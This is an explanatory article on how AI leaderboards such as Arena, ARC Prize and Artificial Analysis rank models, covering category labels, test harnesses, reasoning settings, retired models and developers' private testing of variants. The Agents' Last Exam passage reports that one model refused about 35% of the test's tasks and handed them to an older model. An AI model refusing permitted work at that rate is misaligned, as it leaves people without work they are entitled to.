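| Data processing and analysis | 0.60 |

None of the eight Claude models in the data made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics, where it won 138 votes and lost 30. Someone choosing a model to analyze spreadsheets or solve equations would probably have overlooked these models on the default page.

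Some of the variation is random, because models get few votes in a small topic and chance can change their order. Jung and colleagues also used win rates without style control. In 2024 style control raised several Claude models, so Arena's own scores might have placed those models higher overall and shown a smaller contrast. Still, a record of 138 wins and 30 losses is hard to explain by chance.

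The analysis also found votes that carried little information. More than 1,000 prompts were simple greetings, and voters chose a winner in 79% of these contests even though the answers often hardly differed. Another 205 prompts asked how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry". Since July 2025, Arena has limited the effect of such repetition by capping the number of votes it keeps on the most frequent prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes.

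The default category also affects which model appears to lead in Arena's own tables. In October 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score, and GPT-4.5 Preview shared first rank with it. On hard prompts, a version of Claude Opus 4.1 led with 1484 points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was joint third with 1462 and GPT-4.5 Preview was seventh with 1434 (LMArena, *Text Arena*, 2025). By the Bradley-Terry formula, Claude's 50-point lead over GPT-4.5 Preview corresponds to a win rate of about 57%.

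A model can lead most of the categories without leading overall. Around March 2026, LMArena's overview page listed each model's overall rank and its rank in seven categories. Claude Opus 4.6 was first overall and in two categories, while the version that reasons before answering was third overall but first in four categories. This is possible because the categories overlap and many everyday prompts fall outside all of them.

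### How prompts get their categories

Visitors who choose a category still depend on how Arena labels the prompts. Arena uses a language model for this, which it replaced in 2025. In the category for prompts that test whether a model follows detailed instructions, only 57% of the prompts the old labeller selected belonged there, judged against the combined labels of four stronger models. The new labeller raised that to 89%, but it found only 70% of the prompts that belonged in the category, down from 89%. The category shrank considerably as a result. In October 2025 Arena also removed prompts that only looked like code from the coding category, including old prompts, so a model's coding rank could change without any new votes.

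A category's name can also mislead. In November 2025 Arena added an "Expert" category and eight for groups of occupations. According to the changelog, Arena selects the expert prompts from ordinary users' prompts by the depth of reasoning and the specificity they require, although the help guide describes them as the work of "expert contributors". They make up 5.5% of all prompts. The Expert ranking therefore covers difficult questions, but experts did not necessarily write them or judge the answers.

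By November 2026 the text page described its purpose more narrowly, with the question "Which model is the best at everyday chat?" Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led 427 models with 1,527 points, 7 more than Gemini 4 Argon. The page also recommended two cheaper models, including MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which had 1,481 points and cost about a tenth as much as Gemini 4 Carbon. By the formula, people would prefer Gemini 4 Carbon's answer to MiMo's about 57% of the time, so many readers might reasonably choose the cheaper model. The recommendation shows that option to people who look only at the top of the page.

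### Corrections for votes from direct chats

Arena has since used the method behind style control to correct two other biases. For a long time, direct chats, in which a user talks to one model of their choice, did not affect the leaderboard. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of direct-chat sessions into contests between two randomly chosen models. It started counting the votes from these contests on 12 May and planned to add those from the previous two months gradually.

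These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the organisation whose model had answered earlier in the conversation. If a user had been talking to a Google model, for example, another Google model had an advantage. Arena added a feature for each bias to the Bradley-Terry calculation for the text, vision, search and document tables. As with length, the software estimates a coefficient for each feature and ranks the models by the strength that remains after adjusting for these biases.

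The changelog does not give the size of either bias. If the left-hand answer won 53% of contests between equally strong models, its position would be worth about 21 points. This bias should mostly cancel out over many votes if each model appears equally often on both sides. Without the correction, the advantage from the earlier turns would not cancel out, and could add points to the models of companies that people most often choose for direct chats.

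LMArena had seen a similar pattern in July 2025. After voting, people could continue the conversation with two new models, with the winning answer kept as context. Gemini models did worse in these later rounds, but the drop was smaller when the previous winning answer came from a Gemini model. Results for OpenAI's models were mixed, so the pattern may not apply equally to every company's models.

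Correcting for position is easy to justify, because being on the left does not make an answer better. The case for the other correction is less clear. It makes the ranking fairer for most readers, who want to know how good a model is in general, but a model that continues a conversation smoothly may be more useful to someone who always uses the same company's models.

The new votes also changed what "Overall" measures. Prompts from direct chats tend to be longer and harder, and more of them involve coding, so including them gives coding more weight in the default ranking. In the example above, raising that weight from 26% to 30% was enough to put model X in the lead.

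## ARC Prize and Artificial Analysis: which entries and settings a chart includes

ARC Prize and Artificial Analysis run their own tests, so they decide which models and settings to test before a reader can filter anything. ARC Prize is a nonprofit that makes the ARC-AGI benchmarks, sets of puzzles and games that people can solve without special training. Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations into one headline score, the Intelligence Index. On both sites in 2026, the apparent leader has depended on which entries a chart included.

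### ARC Prize's admission rules

ARC Prize runs each test once and caps the cost of each run on its hidden tasks at $10,000. Commercial models must come from an API with revenue above $10 million a month. ARC Prize reasons that a company with that many customers needs a model that works well in general and has less reason to tune it to one benchmark. It may also remove old models from the list.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost because the organisation considers efficiency part of the intelligence it is measuring. A note under the chart on 9 September 2026 read "Only systems which required less than $10,000 to run are shown." This limit reflects the same view of intelligence, and it also saves the organisation money.

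ARC Prize has not applied this rule consistently. Claude Opus 4.8 set a record of 1.5% on ARC-AGI-3 but cost more than $10,000 to run on the 55 hidden games. In posts collected as *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize acknowledged the overrun, published the score anyway and promised a maximum cost per game in future. Its later *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists 12 runs of the model, costing between $17,332 and $49,791 each. If ARC Prize had enforced the limit, none of these runs would have appeared, and the top score among models released by then would have been 35% instead of Astra's 99.9%.

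The limit keeps some systems off the verified list. DreamTeam, a team of six AI agents, scored 38.1% in May 2026 at a cost of $18,000, which alone disqualifies it from verification. It appears instead on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where most results are unverified. Another system there, Vision – Continual Learning v1, scored 63.1% for only $4,788. Both scores were higher than any verified score until Astra's in September. But both systems played the public games, which developers can study in advance, so their scores may be inflated.

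Data retention has also affected which models are listed, because ARC Prize requires AI companies to keep no copies of its hidden tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic would have retained the questions. Astra led the table, but Willison pointed out in September that Fable 5, which he saw as Astra's main competitor, still had no published ARC-AGI-3 result.

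### Two setups and two leaders

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal, and the score depends partly on how few actions it takes. ARC Prize tests models on these games with two setups, which it calls harnesses:

- The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. The model remembers earlier turns only through notes that it chooses to carry forward.
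- The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations.

In November 2026 the two harnesses put OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models in opposite orders:

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.72% |

The Standard scores come from two November 2026 posts in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter: *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, which quotes ARC Prize, and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The other two scores are in the table on ARC Prize's *Results* page. Claude's 97.72% is presumably its Provider Adapter score, since it is far above 79% and ARC Prize describes only these two harnesses.

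ARC Prize introduced the second harness after a dispute with OpenAI. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the official test, against 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI then ran its model with its own memory features and announced a higher score than Claude's. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model. ARC Prize replied that its official scores left out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. OpenAI and ARC Prize also disagreed about whether the official test used an outdated kind of API that put OpenAI's model at a disadvantage.

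When GPT-6 Astra came out, ARC Prize published results from both the Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses and said they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, much as SWE-bench's shared agent does. The Provider Adapter harness measures how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize promised to report both results on its leaderboard, "with each evaluation condition clearly labeled", and made the same promise in its testing policy.

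The Results page is less clear because its table has one ARC-AGI-3 column and no column for the harness. Claude Fable 5.2 is fourth in that column, behind GPT-6.2, the original GPT-6 and Gemini 4 Carbon, although it beats GPT-6.2 Astra by almost 9 points on the Standard harness. The column also includes scores from before the second harness existed. A reader who compares GPT-5.6 with GPT-6 sees a jump from 7.78% to 99.95%, but GPT-6 reached only 62.7% on the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for declaring the start of the AGI era based on the higher figure.

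The Provider Adapter score is more relevant to someone who plans to use OpenAI's memory features, but it no longer distinguishes the best models well because they all score close to 100%. GPT-6 Astra's scores on that harness ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, depending on its reasoning setting. That range is wider than the gap between GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, so the reasoning setting could matter more than the choice of model.

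The Results table also combines results from different reasoning settings in a single row. It gives Claude Opus 5 scores of 97.5%, 90.4% and 30.16% on the three ARC-AGI benchmarks. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) shows that the 90.4% came from the "Max" setting and the 30.16% from "High", because there was too little time to run ARC-AGI-3 at Max. The GPT-6 row covers three models, Astra, Sol and Luna.

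### Which models Artificial Analysis selects

Artificial Analysis tests far more models than its main charts show. Its Intelligence Index chart included 28 of 480 tracked models in April 2026, according to the blog post *How to choose the right AI model for the right job*. In August, the company's home page described its selection as "leading AI models", so a visitor would expect to find the top model there.

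In early November, the Japanese version of Artificial Analysis' home page, *AIの独立分析*, had a table that ranked 15 models in six fields, including law, engineering and economics. Claude Opus 5.5 came first in all six. Gemini 4 Carbon was not in the table, even though the news feed on the same page listed it as the new number 1 on the Intelligence Index. The fields use different mixes of tests from the main index, so Gemini might not have led any of them. But the ranks were recomputed among the 15 selected models, so adding Gemini could have moved any of them down.

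Readers can change which models are selected, though at least one programmer found the controls inadequate. Greasy Fork's *artificialanalysis.ai* page offers a browser script for people who find the default layout "too restrictive". The script opens a searchable list of all the models, lets readers pick some and creates a link that saves their selection.

Another option is the full table, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, which compares more than 250 models. Even this table may omit retired models by default. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Performance Leaderboard* on Hugging Face loads it through an address that contains "deprecation=all", which suggests that the setting is needed to show them.

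Unlike ARC Prize, Artificial Analysis includes models that outsiders cannot run. Its *Comparison of Models* labels them "No publicly available API".

### Several settings of one model

Many developers let users choose how much a model reasons before it answers. More reasoning often improves the answer but takes longer and usually costs more. Artificial Analysis tests these settings separately. On 26 October 2026 its news feed listed six evaluations of GPT-6.1 Terra, from "Non-reasoning" to "Max".

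If each setting counts as an entry, one developer can take several of the top places. On 24 November, the summary above the full table listed Claude Fable 5.2 at its "max" setting first, the same model at "xhigh" second, GPT-6.2 Astra third, and Claude Fable 5.2 at "high" fourth. A week earlier, Artificial Analysis had announced GPT-6.2 as the number 2 model. Both positions are correct, because Astra is second among models and third among settings. Someone who looks only at the top four could mistake Anthropic's three entries for three different models.

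Other charts avoid this by showing only each model's highest-scoring setting. A July post by Artificial Analysis (2026) went further and listed one model per developer, with Anthropic first, OpenAI second and the Chinese company Moonshot AI third. Such lists give a better picture of the competition between developers, but they hide what the top score costs. Two invented models show why this matters:

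| Entry | Score | Cost per task | Place among all settings | Place with highest setting only | Place among entries costing $5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (max) | 65 | $26 | 1 | 1 | hidden |
| A (high) | 63 | $12 | 2 | hidden | hidden |
| B (max) | 62 | $4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| A (medium) | 58 | $5 | 4 | hidden | 2 |
| B (high) | 57 | $2 | 5 | hidden | 3 |

Model A leads if the chart shows only the highest settings. But B is the better choice for a buyer who can spend up to $5 a task, because A scores four points lower than B at that price. This buyer would wrongly choose A from the highest-setting chart, or from the full list if it has no cost column.

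The actual differences are similar in size. In the full table for 24 November, the leading entry scored 65 and cost $26.54 per task, more than six times as much as the next entry, which scored 62 and cost $4.00.

Artificial Analysis publishes the information needed to avoid this mistake, but in separate charts. One plots every setting of the selected models by score and cost. Its "Pareto line" connects the entries that no other entry beats on one measure without being worse on the other. In the example above, A (medium) would be below the line because B (max) scores higher and costs less. ARC Prize's leaderboard also plots score against cost, and it joins the points for each model's reasoning levels. Both charts let readers see how much a higher setting adds to a model's score and cost.

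### An entry that combined two models

On 9 June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place on the Intelligence Index with 64.9 points, about 5 more than GPT-5.5, the best model from any other company. The announcement also disclosed that Fable 5 had fallen back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, in about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions. Opus 4.8 could answer when Anthropic's safeguards against harmful requests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology flagged a message.

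It is debatable whether such an entry belongs on a chart of models, because the chart then compares one company's pair of models with other companies' single models. In its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis promises to test all models "under identical conditions". It also says that a model may lose points when its provider's API blocks a question, but describes the effect as immaterial. An entry with a fallback model can still earn points on a blocked question.

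The opposing argument is that customers buy a service, and anyone who used Fable 5 in the ordinary way would have received the fallback answers too. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* gives this some support, since it aims to measure "the real-world performance customers experience". But that passage is about speed and price tests, and the same page defines a model as a single large language model. The fallback answers also probably made Fable 5 look less capable than it was, because they came from Opus 4.8, a weaker model.

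The choice could have affected the ranking. If Opus 4.8 succeeded on about 60% of the tasks passed to it, its answers contributed roughly 0.08 × 60, or 4.8 points. If Artificial Analysis had counted those tasks as failures, Fable 5 would have scored about 60, level with GPT-5.5. This estimate is rough because the evaluations have different weights and the flagged questions may have been unusually hard. Fable 5 would probably have kept its lead on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. It scored 53%, more than 7 points ahead of the next model, and fell back to Opus 4.8 on 9% of the questions. If Opus 4.8 did about as well on those questions as on the rest of the test, its answers added around 4 points.

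How an entry is labeled matters more to readers than whether it is allowed. By November, Artificial Analysis marked several Claude entries "Default Fallback" in its comparison table. Readers could see from this label that a second model may have helped, but not how often. The team behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, gave more detail. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the test's tasks and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the team compared Fable 5 with other models on the tasks it had completed alone and, separately, on those where Opus 4.8 had contributed. Readers could use the first comparison to judge Fable 5 itself and both comparisons to judge the service.

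## Arena: models retired from the public table

Like ARC Prize and Artificial Analysis, Arena chooses which models to test, but it also has to choose which to stop testing, because votes on old models leave fewer for newer ones. A 2025 audit found that Arena had almost stopped testing most of the models on its leaderboard, usually without announcing it.

### Hiding a row and ending battles

Arena calls each contest between two models a battle. It can retire a model in several ways, which affect the scores differently:

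| What Arena does | The retired model's row | Other models' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the row | disappears | do not change |
| Ends the model's battles | can stay, but gets no new votes | still reflect its old battles |
| Discards the model's votes | disappears | can change at once |

A model's score can still change after Arena stops entering it in battles, because the Bradley-Terry calculation estimates all scores together. If one of its old opponents goes on to beat stronger models, the retired model's score rises too.

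Arena can also discard only some of a model's votes. In July 2026, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

### The 2025 audit

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied 243 public models that appeared on Arena between January 2024 and April 2025. Arena's published code listed 47 of them as deprecated (retired), but 205 of the 243 averaged ten or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025. Singh and colleagues called this silent deprecation, because Arena had cut these models' share of battles to almost nothing without telling their developers. They did not specify whether the average was per day or over some other interval.

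Most of the team worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, as the paper acknowledges. The counts come from the leaderboard's public history, so others can check them.

The 205 inactive models must include some of the 47 on the official list, since the two numbers add up to more than the total of 243. Readers can reconstruct the counts for each type of licence from the paper's percentages. Here, "open-source" models have a permissive licence and "open-weight" models have a more restrictive one.

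| Licence | Models | Withdrawn and officially listed | Withdrawn silently | All withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 120 | 36 | 60 | 96 (80%) |
| Open-weight | 82 | 2 | 71 | 73 (89%) |
| Open-source | 41 | 0 | 36 | 36 (88%) |
| Total | 243 | 38 | 167 | 205 (84%) |

On this reading, Arena silently withdrew 167 models, of which 107 (64%) were open-weight or open-source. The paper reports the same share. The reconstruction does not account for nine of the 47 officially listed models.

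Arena was only slightly more likely to withdraw open models from battles than closed ones, but it was much less likely to disclose their withdrawal. The official list included 36 of the 96 closed models that Arena had withdrawn, but only 2 of the 109 open ones.

Arena may not have deliberately retired all of these models. It gave more battles to new models and to those in the top ten, which left fewer for the rest. Variants that companies were testing privately also took some of the battles.

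Arena's rule for official retirement allowed it to retire a model after 3,000 votes if the same series had two newer models "and/or" more than three providers offered strictly better models at the same price or less. Singh and colleagues objected that nobody outside Arena could check whether it followed this rule. The "and/or" made it unclear whether one condition was enough, and a model's price can depend on who hosts it.

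### How retirement can distort the scores

The Bradley-Terry model can compare two models that have never faced each other if both have faced a third. If A beats B in 64% of battles, A is about 100 points ahead of B. If B beats C equally often, A is rated about 200 points ahead of C and would be expected to win 76% of their battles. But this assumes that users ask for similar things in both sets of battles. If they don't, B's results against C may be a poor guide to how A would do against C.

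Suppose Arena starts with models A, B and C. In the first period users ask only for help with writing. In the second they ask only for help with coding, and model D joins. Each pair of active models has 100 battles per period.

| Pair | Period 1 (writing) | Period 2 (coding) |
|---|---|---|
| A against B or C | A wins 43% | A wins 64% if still active |
| B against C | each wins 50% | each wins 50% |
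| D against B or C | no battles | D wins 57% |
| A against D | no battles | A wins 57% if still active |

If Arena retires A after the first period, the calculation puts A 49 points below B and C, because A lost to both at writing. It puts D 49 points above B and C, because D beat both at coding. D therefore leads A by 98 points, which predicts that D would win 64% of their battles. In fact, A would win 57% of their coding battles.

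The table below gives the scores with and without A's retirement, with B and C set at 1100:

| Model | Score if A retires | Score if A stays |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1051 | 1135 |
| B | 1100 | 1100 |
| C | 1100 | 1100 |
| D | 1149 | 1128 |

A ranks last if it retires and first if it stays. Its retirement also increases D's lead over B and C from 28 points to 49, even though D's results against them are the same in both cases. Hiding A's row would remove its misleading score from the page, but D's lead would still be 49 points.

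The mix of prompts on Arena changes over time. Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian prompts rose from 1% to 15.7% between April 2023 and December 2024. A model that was good at Russian but retired in 2023 would have had little chance to benefit from this shift.

A second problem occurs if the models split into two groups with no battles between them. Adding 100 points to the score of every model in one group would then fit the votes equally well, so the gap between the groups is arbitrary. If there are battles between the groups but one group won them all, the best-fitting gap is infinite.

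Arena's models are unlikely to split into groups that no battles connect, as long as Arena keeps old battles in the calculation. Retired models then still link the opponents they faced, and a new model only has to face opponents that are already linked to the rest. But comparisons through a long chain of opponents are less precise. If each step has a standard error of 10 points, a chain of four independent steps has a standard error of 20.

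### Two simulations

Singh and colleagues simulated both problems. In the first simulation, four models had 2,000 battles in two phases, and the tasks shifted from mostly one kind to mostly another.

| Chance of beating D | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 80% |
| B | 90% | 20% |
| C | 70% | 10% |

When D stayed for both phases, the ranking reflected all the models' results on both tasks. When D left after the first phase, B and C ranked higher than they should have, while A and D ranked lower. B and C's early wins over D still counted, but the later battles against D, which they would mostly have lost, never took place.

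In the second simulation, seven models with known strengths between 1000 and 1450 fought 2,000 battles. When every model could meet every other, the calculation ranked all seven correctly. When each model could meet only some of the others, it still ranked the top three correctly but got the order of the bottom four wrong.

The simulations show that these errors can occur, but they don't measure how large the errors are on Arena. In the first simulation, B's chance of beating D falls from 90% to 20%, equivalent to a swing of more than 600 points. Such extreme reversals are probably rare among real models. Arena's leading models also often face each other directly, so retiring old models probably has little effect on the leaders' order. Scores are less reliable for the retired models themselves and for models with few recent battles.

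### What Arena changed

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* called several of the audit's other claims incorrect but did not dispute the count of 205. LMArena promised to explain more clearly how it retires models from battles and to mark the retired ones.

According to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, a public list has recorded every model retired from battles since 15 June 2025. The policy allowed LMArena to remove a model from the leaderboard a month after it went offline, because the rankings relied on live comparisons.

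The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps the public list and gives three examples of reasons to retire a model: the public can no longer use it, its series has a newer version, or several providers offer models that are cheaper and strictly better. These are only examples, so Arena has more freedom than under the old rule, and outsiders still cannot predict which models it will retire.

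The list also does not solve the main problem the audit found, because a model can remain eligible for battles but hardly ever appear in one. The April version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), stated that new and leading models might get more battles. The current version mentions only "adjustments" to protect the leaderboard and the user experience. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to classify as deprecated any model it no longer samples regularly.

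Arena also changed the calculation on 23 July 2025, when it introduced a weighting scheme that gives less weight to common kinds of battles and more to rare ones. One reason was that retired models cannot collect more votes. The change also widened the confidence intervals.

The policy states that because of this weighting, the scores "remain unbiased" however Arena chooses the models for its battles. This claim is too strong if models' strengths depend on the prompt. In the four-model example, weighting would not change the scores after A's retirement, because those scores already fit every recorded battle exactly. Weighting can correct for having too many battles of one kind, but it cannot show how A would have done at coding.

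On 5 August 2025 Arena clarified that battles between a model listed in the table and one missing from it still count towards the listed model's score, because they provide evidence about its strength. Arena had always included these battles in the score calculation, but now it also included them in the displayed vote totals. Visitors might have mistaken the resulting rise in a model's vote count for new votes.

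Arena's changelog refers readers to GitHub for news of retirements, although it also lists a few. On 24 June 2026, Arena retired a preview version of Qwen3.7 Plus from its vision leaderboard and added the finished version. A reader who had seen the preview's score would need the changelog to learn why it was gone.

### Charts that show only the top 25

Leaderboards can hide retired models from charts as well as tables. LLM Arena, a separate leaderboard for Russian-language chatbots, published code that includes a function to remove deprecated models from its charts. The developers seem to have borrowed from Arena, since they described the update as adding "new features from arena".

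The function removes any models on a list of those to hide, then by default keeps only the top 25 of the rest. Retired models could therefore be missing from the charts even if the list is empty, because old models tend to have low scores. On a leaderboard with 243 models, such a chart would leave out about nine in ten.

The charts could also show different sets of 25 models, because one ranked models by score and another by average win rate. If hiding models left only one or two, the function returned the original chart, including the hidden models.

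The code for LLM Arena's table did not impose a limit of 25. After hiding models, it recomputed each remaining model's rank by counting only the visible models whose confidence intervals were entirely above that model's. If a retired model was the only one clearly better than the model below it, hiding the retired model would have moved the lower one up to rank 1 with no new votes.

Arena's own charts may have worked differently. *arena-hard-leaderboard-fix*, a change to Arena's Hugging Face page proposed by tianle-li-nexusflow, contains a short program that loads the latest results and passes them to a function stored elsewhere. The program itself has no limit of 25, so there is no good evidence that Arena's visitors saw shortened charts.

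### Whether Arena should retire old models

Arena has good practical reasons to retire models. Companies switch off old ones, users prefer to talk to good ones, and running them all costs money. Arena (2026) also removes some models from the modes where users choose the model, to keep the site reliable.

Votes are also limited. Arena collected about 3 million in its first two years, or roughly 4,100 a day. If it had divided the battles equally among 243 models, each would have received about 34 votes a day, and a new model would have needed three months to reach 3,000. A model that appears in a tenth of all battles can reach that number in about a week, which is a large benefit to visitors who want to know how a new model compares with its rivals.

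Retiring models makes comparisons over time less reliable. Arena has released the full history of its published leaderboards, so readers can look up models that are no longer in the table. The average score of the top five text models rose from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500. A 500-point lead would mean winning about 95% of battles. But the early leaders have probably never been compared directly with the current ones, so this figure depends on a long chain of comparisons, and Arena changed its scoring method during that period. Readers can use the history to see where a model used to rank, but not how well it would handle today's prompts.

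Singh and colleagues proposed retiring the lowest-scoring 30% of models within each of three groups, closed, open-weight and open-source, once their scores had settled. Outsiders could easily check whether Arena followed this rule, and it would treat the three groups equally. But applying it repeatedly would still remove most of the old models that connect current scores to earlier ones.

Arena could instead keep a few old models in occasional battles. If ten of them each appeared in 1% of battles, each would get about 1,200 battles a month at the earlier rate, and at least 90% of battles would still be between newer models. Open-weight models would suit this best, because their developers cannot switch off copies that Arena runs itself.

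## Private testing, selective reporting and manipulated votes

Retiring old models leaves more battles for newer ones, including some not on the leaderboard. Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under code names, and the public sees a score only if the model is released. A developer can test several versions, release the best and leave the other results unpublished. In April 2025, a dispute over Meta's Llama 4 Maverick drew attention to these tests. The version that ranked second on Arena was not the one Meta had released.

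### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In its launch announcement, quoted in Willison's *llama 4*, Meta praised Maverick's ratio of performance to cost and cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". Meta therefore combined the released model's cost with another version's score.

The experimental version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. Testers then noticed that it differed from the released version, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports. The released version came 32nd when LMArena tested it. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* says this put it below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

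Meta did not deny that the versions differed. In The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel calls the experimental one "a chat optimized version" that "also performs well on LMArena", and says that Meta tries many custom variants. LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and promised to update its policies.

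In those battles, the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Style control adjusts for four features, which cover length and some kinds of formatting but not emoticons.

LMArena was partly responsible. It later wrote that it had always published results only for publicly available models, but its leaderboard included the experimental Maverick, which the public could not download.

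### Counting the private tests

Singh and colleagues investigated private testing in the same audit that counted Arena's retired models. Their records covered about 2 million battles and models from 42 providers. LMSYS (2024) had promised to release data on models that never reached the leaderboard, under the label "anonymous". But Singh and colleagues found that the public datasets left out private battles.

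They therefore looked for private models on the site itself. From January to March 2025 they ran 5,864 battles, about 150 a day, and asked the models to identify themselves. Arena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so the search should not have affected the rankings.

| Provider | Private models on the main leaderboard | Additional private models on the vision leaderboard |
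|---|---|---|
| Meta | 27 | 16 |
| Google | 10 | 0 |
| Amazon | 7 | 0 |
| Cohere | 4 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 |
| xAI | 1 | 0 |

The counts are approximate because they rely on the models' answers about themselves, and 14 more models gave no clear answer. Meta was preparing Llama 4 during this period, so its total may have been unusually high. In their abstract for the NeurIPS conference, Singh and colleagues attribute the 27 variants to "one provider" without naming Meta.

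The practice may have begun earlier. A Gemini model took first place on 14 November 2024, a ChatGPT model replaced it on 20 November, and another Gemini model took the lead a day later. Singh and colleagues thought Google was unlikely to have developed a new model in a week and suspected that it had been testing several at once. This evidence is circumstantial, but LMArena has never denied that companies test several versions. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models. Some of the tested models later joined the leaderboard, so fewer than 300 results remain unpublished.

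### Whether every developer had the same chance

Singh and colleagues accused Arena of an undisclosed policy that favoured a few large companies. They found no private models from academic labs. They did not know that others were testing several variants until they contacted Arena in November 2024 about how rarely their own model appeared in battles.

LMArena replied that it had published its rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as it had room for. Larger companies tested more because they developed more models. LMArena had confirmed that it helped Meta with its tests "like we have helped many other model providers", according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

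Both accounts could be accurate. LMArena had published rules for testing unreleased models, but in the same reply it promised to "explicitly state" in a future policy that everyone could test multiple variants. A small lab that read the earlier rules might not have known that it could. LMArena added the sentence to its policy in mid-2025.

LMArena also pointed out it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Cohere was the main employer of Singh and colleagues, who wrote the audit, so this was a fair point about access. But the comparison left out Meta and Google, which tested more models than Cohere by the audit's count. Singh and colleagues also say that Cohere had never tested privately before it submitted variants for their experiment.

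Cohere competes on Arena and LMArena runs it, so both had a stake in the dispute. The most useful evidence is therefore what outsiders can check or what both sides accept.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

Selective reporting raises a score even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer tests ten identical copies of a model. Each copy gets different opponents, prompts and voters, so its score is its true strength plus a random error. The best score falls below the true strength only if all ten errors are negative. If positive and negative errors are equally likely, the chance of this is 1 in 1,024.

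If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard error $\sigma$, the expected best score among $N$ equal variants is

$$E[\text{best of } N] = \mu + c_N\,\sigma$$

where $\mu$ is their true strength and $c_N$ is a number that grows slowly with $N$. The last column below assumes that each variant gets 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, which gives a standard error of about 6.3 points.

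| Variants tested | Expected excess in standard errors ($c_N$) | Expected excess in Arena points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues proved that the excess does not depend on the normal distribution. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that one variant scores $x$ or less. If the scores are independent, the probability that all $N$ variants score $x$ or less is $F(x)^N$, which is smaller whenever $F(x)$ is between 0 and 1. The expected excess is the area between the two curves:

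$$E[\text{best of } N] - E[\text{one score}] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left(F(x) - F(x)^N\right) dx$$

This is positive for any $N$ of two or more, unless the scores do not vary. The Bradley-Terry calculation treats the winning variant's votes like any other model's, so it does not correct for this.

A weaker model can therefore overtake a stronger one. Suppose one developer tests ten variants, each with a true strength of 1400, and publishes the best score, while another submits a single model with a true strength of 1405. The first developer's published score will average 1410, a lead of 5 points. Singh and colleagues produced the same kind of reversal in a simulation.

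### How much private testing adds in practice

According to the audit's summary, testing ten variants raises the best score by about 100 points, but its main text gives about 50 points for twenty variants. The two figures cannot both describe the same simulation, because testing more variants can only raise the expected best score.

In its technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena objected that the simulation drew scores from a normal distribution whose spread the researchers had chosen, and that this spread determined the result. A gain of 50 points from twenty variants implies a spread of about 27 points, roughly four times the standard error in the table above. The current paper describes simulated battles and a Bradley-Terry calculation, so the team may have changed the method since. LMArena's own simulation, which used identical variants and real Arena data, produced a gain of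 about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. That is close to the 14 in the table, which makes LMArena's estimate of the effect of luck more credible than the audit's.

However, 10 points can be enough to change the leader. Gemini 4 Carbon led the text leaderboard by only 7 points in November 2026.

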